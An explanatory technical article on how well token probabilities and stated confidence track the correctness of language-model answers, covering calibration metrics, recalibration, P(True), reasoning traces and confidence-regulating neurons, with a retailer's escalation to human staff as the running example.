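# Token probabilities and verbalised confidence as measures of how reliable a commercial language model's answers are

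## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Many companies now use large language models, which are computer programs that write text, to answer their customers' questions. A retailer's model, for example, might handle questions about refunds and deliveries. Most of its answers are right, but the wrong ones read just as smoothly, and staff can check only some answers before they go out. The retailer can use confidence scores to choose which ones to check, sending answers that score above a threshold straight to the customer and the rest to a person.

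*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the same choice for automated work. The model makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being correct, and escalates to a human when the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of an error compared with the cost of a person's time. A model can hand over the right cases in practice. The customer-service agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) passed cases to staff with precision and recall above 90%, so more than nine in ten of its handoffs were warranted and it missed fewer than one in ten of the cases that needed one.

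A company can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities a model gave to the words in its answer (token confidence), or it can ask the model how sure it is (verbalised confidence).

### How a model writes, and what a customer can see

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the customer's question, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

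$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Providers return these probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) has a worked example in which gpt-4o-mini sorts news headlines into categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, "Art" got a logprob of −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" got −4.278, or 1.39%. The two logprobs differ by 4.25, as do the two logits, so "Art" is about 70 times as likely as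 "Sports" ($e^{4.25} \approx 70$). The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of the token logprobs.

The retailer probably does not run the model itself. It sends each question to a provider such as OpenAI through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies, and sees only what the reply contains. As of September 2026, the reply described in OpenAI's *Create a model response* contains the text of the answer, any citations and, on request, a logprob for each token and for some likely alternatives. The retailer can also request the tokens of the model's reasoning, but these are encrypted, so it can send them back in a later request but cannot read them. The documented reply does not include logits or the model's internal activations.

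Whether developers can get logprobs depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they get no logprobs from those two. In a forum thread about an earlier generation, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs to judge confidence in answers describes losing them after moving to gpt-5-mini and asks for an alternative.

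### Calibration and discrimination

To test a score, the retailer needs a sample of answers, with the score for each and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures need nothing more and that most benchmarks already supply both. Free-form replies to customers take more work to test, because many replies can be acceptable and someone has to decide what counts as right.

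Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are right. If ten answers score 0.9 but only six are right, the accuracy is 0.6 and the score is overconfident by 0.3.

Discrimination is separate from calibration and measures whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. Suppose the retailer's model is right 70% of the time. If every answer scores 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one scores 0.91, the scores are far too high on average, but a threshold of 0.95 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

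Researchers measure the two properties in several ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score. The flat score has an ECE of zero. The inflated score's ECE depends a little on the grouping. It is 0.266 with ten equal-width groups, which put all the answers in the top group, and 0.28 with twenty, which separate the answers scored 0.91 from those scored 0.99. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same groups and shows where on the scale the two differ.

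The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The flat score gets 0.21 and the inflated score about 0.25, so the flat score does better even though it is useless for routing. This happens because the Brier score combines the two properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it equals the calibration error, minus the resolution (how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers), plus an uncertainty term that depends only on overall accuracy. The uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases. The flat score has no calibration error and no resolution. The inflated score has the best possible resolution, 0.21, but its calibration error of 0.25 outweighs this.

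AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a score that is the same for every answer gets exactly 0.5, no better than guessing.

The accuracy-rejection curve is the test closest to the retailer's problem. It shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a larger share of the answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, is sent to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the best curve any score could achieve. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the retailer keeps a share $c$ of the answers, the accuracy of the kept answers is at most $a/c$, capped at 1. With 70% accuracy, sending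 away the lowest-scoring 10% can raise it to 78%, and sending away 30% can raise it to 100%. The inflated score matches this best curve exactly.

| Measure | Flat score (always 0.7) | Inflated score (0.99 if right, 0.91 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten groups | 0 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy after the lowest 30% go to a person | 70% | 100% |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on their values. That is fair when someone reads the score as a probability, but for routing AUROC seems more useful than calibration. The retailer can use graded examples to correct scores that are too high or too low, but rescaling does little to fix a bad ranking.

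A confidence score can fail at both discrimination and calibration. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 factual questions. They tested two scores: a probability the model stated, and a score computed from the logits when the model checked its own answer. The AUROCs were barely above chance, at 0.559 for the stated probability and 0.596 for the logit-based score. Their calibration errors, measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE, were 0.778 and 0.700 respectively.

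A good calibration figure also depends on the questions tested, so a score that looks calibrated over a whole benchmark can be badly off on one topic. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation decisions. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%. In individual test conditions, however, it ranged from 38 points too low, on loan approvals, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. The retailer therefore has to test the score on its own customers' questions. The providers' published results will be little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

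### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a score on labelled examples so that it matches observed accuracy. The most common method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised as the simplest remedy for overconfident neural networks and often the most effective. It divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

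A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. To choose $T$, the company takes a set of graded examples and finds the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. It does not need the logits, because *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that logprobs give the same result. However, it needs the logprob of every option, and an API may return only the few most likely.

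The retailer has one score $p$ per answer and two possible outcomes, right and wrong. In that case temperature scaling raises the odds, $p/(1-p)$, to the power $1/T$. Of the ten answers that scored 0.9, six were right. To match that accuracy, odds of 9 to 1 have to become 1.5 to 1, which takes a temperature of about 5.4. (Ten answers are far too few for a real fit.) The same temperature turns a score of 0.99 into 0.70 and a score of 0.7 into 0.54. Scaling changes the scores but keeps their order, so ECE can fall a long way while AUROC, the accuracy-rejection curve and the set of answers in the lowest-scoring fifth stay the same.

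With more than two options per question, temperature scaling can change the order of confidence between questions. It never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's answers stay the same. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four options. On one image, the top option has a probability of 0.45 and its closest rival 0.40. On another, the top option has 0.40 and the other three have 0.20 each. At a temperature of 0.3, the first image's confidence rises to 0.594 and the second's rises further, to 0.771, because it has no close rival. In practice the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to image classifiers, calibration improved but the distance from the ideal accuracy-rejection curve hardly changed.

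Two things can make a fitted correction unreliable. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the graded examples contain no mistakes, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into certainty. This could happen to a company with a good model and only a few dozen graded answers, and one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1. Changing the prompt can also make the correction unreliable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before them. Average token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732, and a correction fitted under one prompt did not work under the other. A retailer that rewrites its instructions to the model should expect to recalibrate.

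### Likely wording and true answers

A token probability measures how predictable the next token is, given the text so far. It does not measure whether the finished answer is true. A model can be calibrated for one and not the other, so Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration.

A true answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Say a customer asks how long they have to return a coat, and the model gives a probability of 0.45 to "30 days", 0.35 to "You have 30 days" and 0.20 to "14 days". The first two replies mean the same thing, and their combined probability is 0.80. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) illustrates the problem with "Paris" and "It's Paris", and deals with it by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that the same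 problem distorts multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" split the probability between them, so a correct option with common synonyms scores lower.

A model can also write out its confidence as a number, such as "80% sure". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of confidence score because it is generated text, not a probability of the answer's tokens.

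A high probability does not prove that an answer is true either. In the same guide as the headline example, OpenAI gave gpt-4o an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article only partly covered, the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI notes that such figures measure certainty in the classification, not its correctness. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings would not help here. If the retailer shortened its return period last month and the model learned the old one, every phrasing of "30 days" may be likely but wrong.

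## Confidence read from token probabilities

A company that gets logprobs from its provider still has to turn them into one score per answer. It can read the probability of a single token, combine the probabilities of many tokens, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "True". The same answer can score very differently depending on the method.

### Labels and option letters

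The simplest case is an answer that fits in one token, such as a category or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The score is the probability of that token, often divided by the total probability of all the permitted answers:

$$c_{\text{option}} = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} p(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer the model chose and $A$ is the set of permitted answers. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a lukewarm comment about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" got a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of 97.9%, while "Positive" got 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. The three probabilities add up to 99.0%, so dividing by the total raises "Neutral" to 98.8%. Dong suggests using a threshold on the score, and also sending a comment to a person when the top two logprobs are close.

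The division changes little here, but it matters when the model gives much of its probability to tokens outside the permitted set. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that the choice of normalisation changed ECE by 0.149 on average in small open models, so a published ECE is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they normalised. Chat models also often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly" instead of the letter. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the probabilities at that first token match accuracy poorly. Dong avoids this problem by restricting the model's output to the three labels.

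### Answers of several tokens

For a longer answer, the most direct score is the probability of the whole text, the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty. A threshold on this product would therefore send long answers to a person just because they are long.

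The usual remedy is to take the $n$-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also called the length-normalised probability:

$$c_{\text{geo}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

Both answers then score 0.9. Some researchers use the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the probabilities instead, which reacts less to a single doubtful token.

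| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 tokens at 0.99, 1 at 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 95 tokens at 0.99, 5 at 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Length normalisation helps some models more than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares summed and averaged logprobs on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging cut the ECE from 0.576 to 0.383. For Microsoft's smaller Phi-2, it made almost no difference (0.131 and 0.134).

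In the long report in the last row of the table, suppose the 95 likely tokens are filler and the five doubtful ones are facts, such as amounts and dates, each with an even chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five facts are right is about 3%, but the geometric mean is 0.96 because most of the tokens are filler. The product, 0.01, is closer, but the filler lowers it too, because 95 tokens at 0.99 multiply to 0.38.

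One response is to give some tokens more weight than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, set out the general form:

$$c_{\text{rel}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t^{\,w_t}$$

A weight of 1 for every token gives the product, and a weight of $1/n$ gives the geometric mean. Other schemes put more weight on the tokens that matter most to the meaning or the final answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a cruder scheme that averages only the least likely 10% of tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic. That would give the report a score of 0.745, lower than 0.96 but still far above 3%. The retailer would probably do better to score each amount and date separately, so it could see which ones to check.

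None of these formulas solves the wording problem. In the coat example, the probabilities of the two wordings of the 30-day answer add up to 0.80, but the retailer sees only the probability of the wording the model wrote, which is 0.45 at most. Normalising for length changes each figure but doesn't add them together. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, argue that a model needs to see lettered options before it chooses, because each answer then has only one form. Customers' questions rarely come with options, so the retailer can instead sample several answers and group them by meaning, or turn the answer into a question with two options.

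### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, took the two-option route. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of "True" as a share of the two:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

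Several tokens can stand for each word, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up the probabilities of the common variants, such as those with a leading space or in capitals. The score no longer depends on how many ways the answer can be phrased, but it requires a second request, and the provider has to return logprobs for that request.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and programming tasks. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated. The examples improved the scores' calibration more than their ranking of answers, as measured by AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking whether one of them was correct also helped, though less for programs and long solutions than for short answers.

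P(True) has a weakness in that the model judges its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more difficulty judging their own answers than answers written by people. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a related bias: models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. P(True) can still be better calibrated than the average logprob. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE for the DeepSeek model was 0.320 or 0.339, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.383 for averaged logprobs. For Phi-2, it was 0.064 or 0.080, compared with 0.134.

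### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kadavath and colleagues studied base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on many kinds of lettered multiple-choice question, including questions written to mislead. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but it was sensitive to the format of the question. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

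Customers seldom use base models. Companies train them further to follow instructions and write replies people prefer, and this post-training tends to damage calibration. The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hurt calibration even where they raise accuracy.

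The likely reason is that the kinds of training use different losses. In pretraining, a model's expected loss is lowest when the probability it gives each token matches how often that token comes next. Statisticians call such a loss proper. Training on example replies uses the same loss, but many methods that train on people's preferences do not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this on three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, grouping sampled answers by meaning. The base version and the version trained only on example replies were better calibrated. The version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the replies people preferred, was significantly miscalibrated.

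Rescaling the token probabilities often corrects much of the miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways a temperature could not repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) bases the correction on a base model's probabilities instead of graded answers. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

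How well token probabilities match accuracy also varies widely between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Among newer small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured ECEs from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The retailer cannot assume that a score that worked with one model will work with the next.

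Token probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers better in models that answer without reasoning first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four such models, including GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The option letter's probability predicted correct answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, which is well above chance, but many wrong answers still had high probabilities.

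### Answers that follow a worked solution

Most current models write out some working before they answer, which changes what the answer's probability measures. If the working ends "so the answer is B", the next letter is almost certain to be B, whether or not B is right. The probability then mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion correctly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, was meant to calculate the ECE of both, but the researchers found that any answer mentioned in the reasoning biased the probability of the final choice.

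*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measures the effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer probability in the large majority of settings. For one model on mathematics problems with pictures, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. There were exceptions. For example, when a small Gemma model identified pet breeds, reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.301 to 0.161.

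Scoring the working as well as the answer may get round the problem. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for 2026, finds that individual token probabilities can be poorly calibrated in mathematics but that patterns across the whole solution are more reliable. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same study in more detail in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They gave five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters three sets of arithmetic word problems: 1,319 from GSM8K, 400 from a harder version called GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP. For each response they calculated P(True) and the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, both over every token and over the final answer alone. The table gives the ECEs for three of the models. The geometric mean over the answer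 alone was almost the same as the arithmetic mean.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | All tokens, arithmetic mean | All tokens, geometric mean | Answer only, arithmetic mean | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65% | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 |
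| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32% | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 96% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

The arithmetic mean over all tokens had a lower ECE than either answer-only score for every model and set of problems. The geometric mean over all tokens did too, except in two of the SVAMP results. This seems to be because small differences in token probability add up. When Ma and colleagues plotted the average token probability through Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the values for right and wrong solutions were similar at first and then diverged.

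The answer-only score can be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as Qwen's results show. On both sets of problems, every answer fell into the same confidence group, and the ECE equalled the model's error rate, which was 4.2% on GSM8K and 19% on GSMHard. That can happen only if the score averages almost exactly 1, so it was close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike.

The good results for whole solutions also need some caution. Llama's ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K means that its average score was between 0.77 and 0.88, close to its accuracy of 82%. On GSMHard its accuracy fell to 35%, but if the score was too high in every group there, its average was still about 0.81, hardly different from before. The ECE on GSM8K was therefore low partly because the model's accuracy happened to be close to a typical token probability.

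P(True) was usually better calibrated than the answer-only scores, but it required processing the question and solution again. Ma and colleagues reduced this extra processing by adding the True/False question to the end of the original response, which let the model reuse its earlier computation. This cut the extra tokens processed by 88% on average, and the ECE was as good as or better than the standard version's in 10 of 15 cases.

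On GSMHard, Monte Carlo dropout gave the best-calibrated score for all five models. This method runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change. It needs about five extra runs, plus graded examples to decide how much of the network to switch off. The retailer cannot use it because it does not run the model itself.

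Recalibration reduced most of the errors. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps scores to accuracy with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Fifty graded examples were often enough for a large improvement, and with the full set of examples Llama's answer-only ECE on GSMHard fell from 0.622 to 0.064. The curves did not always work on other datasets or models. One fitted to Llama's answers on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, and one fitted to a Qwen model on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458. Where a score is close to 1 for every answer, as Qwen's answer-only score was, recalibration can do little more than give every answer the same score.

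### Scores over a long reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working, called a reasoning trace, before a short answer. Kumaran measured how well the option letter's probability reflected correctness in two such models, Gemini Flash 3 and a Qwen model. In the median case, correctness explained less than 1% of the variation in that probability. Kumaran attributes this to the uncertainty being spread along the trace rather than concentrated in the final letter.

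Averages over the trace recover some of that information. Li and colleagues tested eight open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Three standard scores computed over the full text had average AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.738, so they were fairly useful for ranking answers. But they were poorly calibrated, with ECEs averaging 33% to 42%, because the scores clustered near the top of the scale. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes the same pattern, with scores above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right.

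The ECEs from Li and colleagues probably overstate the error a user would see. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models they tested, solved 80% of the MATH-500 problems, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 20% over the full set. The reported ECE of its mean token probability is 45%. They calculated ECE on repeated subsamples, which must have contained a larger share of wrong answers than the full set.

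Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method, which picks out the tokens in the reasoning that bear most on the answer and multiplies their probabilities. When they replaced all of those probabilities with one constant, calibration generally improved. The score then depended only on how many tokens the method had picked, so much of its earlier success may have come from the count rather than from the probabilities. Their own score counts the tokens at which two models' predictions of the next token differ strongly. It had an average ECE of 13% and an AUROC of 0.753, but it requires the full text of the reasoning, which OpenAI's API returns only in encrypted form.

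Length causes a similar problem for scores that look for weak stretches of reasoning. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced a method known as DeepConf, which can score a trace by its least confident stretch. It measures confidence at each token from the $k$ most likely candidates:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

Here $p_t^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $t$. When one token has most of the probability, the logarithms of the other tokens' probabilities are very negative, so $c_t$ is high. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The method averages $c_t$ over a sliding window and keeps the lowest average, on the assumption that confidence drops where the reasoning goes wrong, often around words such as "wait".

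Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times, and Mallappa checked whether right solutions scored higher than wrong ones to the same problem. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the AUROC was 0.585 on MATH-500 problems and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking the solutions from shortest to longest did better on MATH-500, at 0.715, and about as well on GSM8K, at 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than chance.

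The explanation is partly statistical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down as the model writes, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. To separate this effect from differences in reasoning quality, Mallappa followed the score within single traces. On MATH-500, the score fell by 0.74 as the trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values to remove the drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

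The test used one small model and compared solutions to the same problem. The retailer has to compare answers to different questions, where a score could still help by separating easy questions from hard ones. Any such score should at least outperform trace length, which can be measured without logprobs.

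## How a model's last layers set its token probabilities

Every score in the previous section depends on how concentrated the model's probability is on one token. Two models can rank the tokens identically and still differ greatly in this concentration, because the last steps of the computation set the size of the logits as well as their order.

### From the residual stream to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, first through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and then through a block of neurons. After the last layer, three operations turn the vector into probabilities.

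The first is the final normalisation. The usual form, LayerNorm, is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $m(x)$ is the average of its entries, $\text{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which adjust each entry separately. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. In both, the division brings long and short vectors to about the same length.

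The model next multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, and the softmax turns them into probabilities.

Changing the scale of the logits can change a model's confidence without changing how it ranks the tokens. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while half those logits (2, 1 and 0) give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the logits after the model has produced them.

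The normalisation lets a model do something similar internally. Suppose a neuron adds to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so the addition has almost no direct effect on any logit. It still makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number. If the variance rises from 1 to 4, the divisor doubles and (leaving $\beta$ aside) every logit halves.

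### Entropy neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that language models contain neurons that work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights but little effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably had some use. The neurons became known as entropy neurons because they change the output's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. In the example above, halving the logits raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83.

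To find out where the output of these entropy neurons lies, Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's unembedding into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. Roughly the last dozen have almost no effect. The neurons' output lies almost entirely in those directions, which together span what the researchers call an effective null space.

They then tested the mechanism by ablating neurons one at a time, fixing each at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring how much the model's prediction loss changed. They repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the output only directly. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two tests gave about the same result. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the divisor could not change.

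Changes in the divisor accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small makes the loss slightly worse when the model's prediction is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text. When the researchers gave the model 100 tokens and then repeated them, the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first copy cut the entropy on the second by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model's confidence down. It seems to respond to the repetition itself, because its activation fell when the researchers disabled the attention heads that detect and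 continue repeated sequences. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the prompt.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the role of the normalisation more directly by replacing the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and briefly retraining the models to cope. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect, as the theory predicts. The model also became more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large for the loss of these neurons alone to explain.

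A component that writes in the null space doesn't necessarily regulate confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, to examine features that lie in this space. Some shifted the output's entropy far more than a random baseline, but others had a negligible effect.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found a second group, which they named token-frequency neurons. These change the logits directly, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of how common each token is. If $f_k$ is the frequency of token $k$ in the training text, the change has this form:

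$$z_k' = z_k + a \log f_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_k' \propto p_k \, f_k^{\,a}$$

A positive $a$ makes common tokens more probable relative to rare ones, and a negative $a$ does the reverse. If one token is 100 times as common as another, $a = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the common token over the rarer one by about 1.6. Unlike a change of scale, changing $a$ can alter which token is most probable.

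The researchers studied these neurons mainly in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, because its training text is public and they could count the tokens. When that model is uncertain, its output tends to move closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, a sensible fallback when the context gives little help. To identify the neurons that control this, the researchers ablated each neuron twice, the second time restoring the part of the logits that follows token frequency. For five selected neurons, restoring that part removed much of the ablation's effect. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and in a larger Pythia model.

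One of these neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. On average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them moves its output towards the tokens' overall frequencies.

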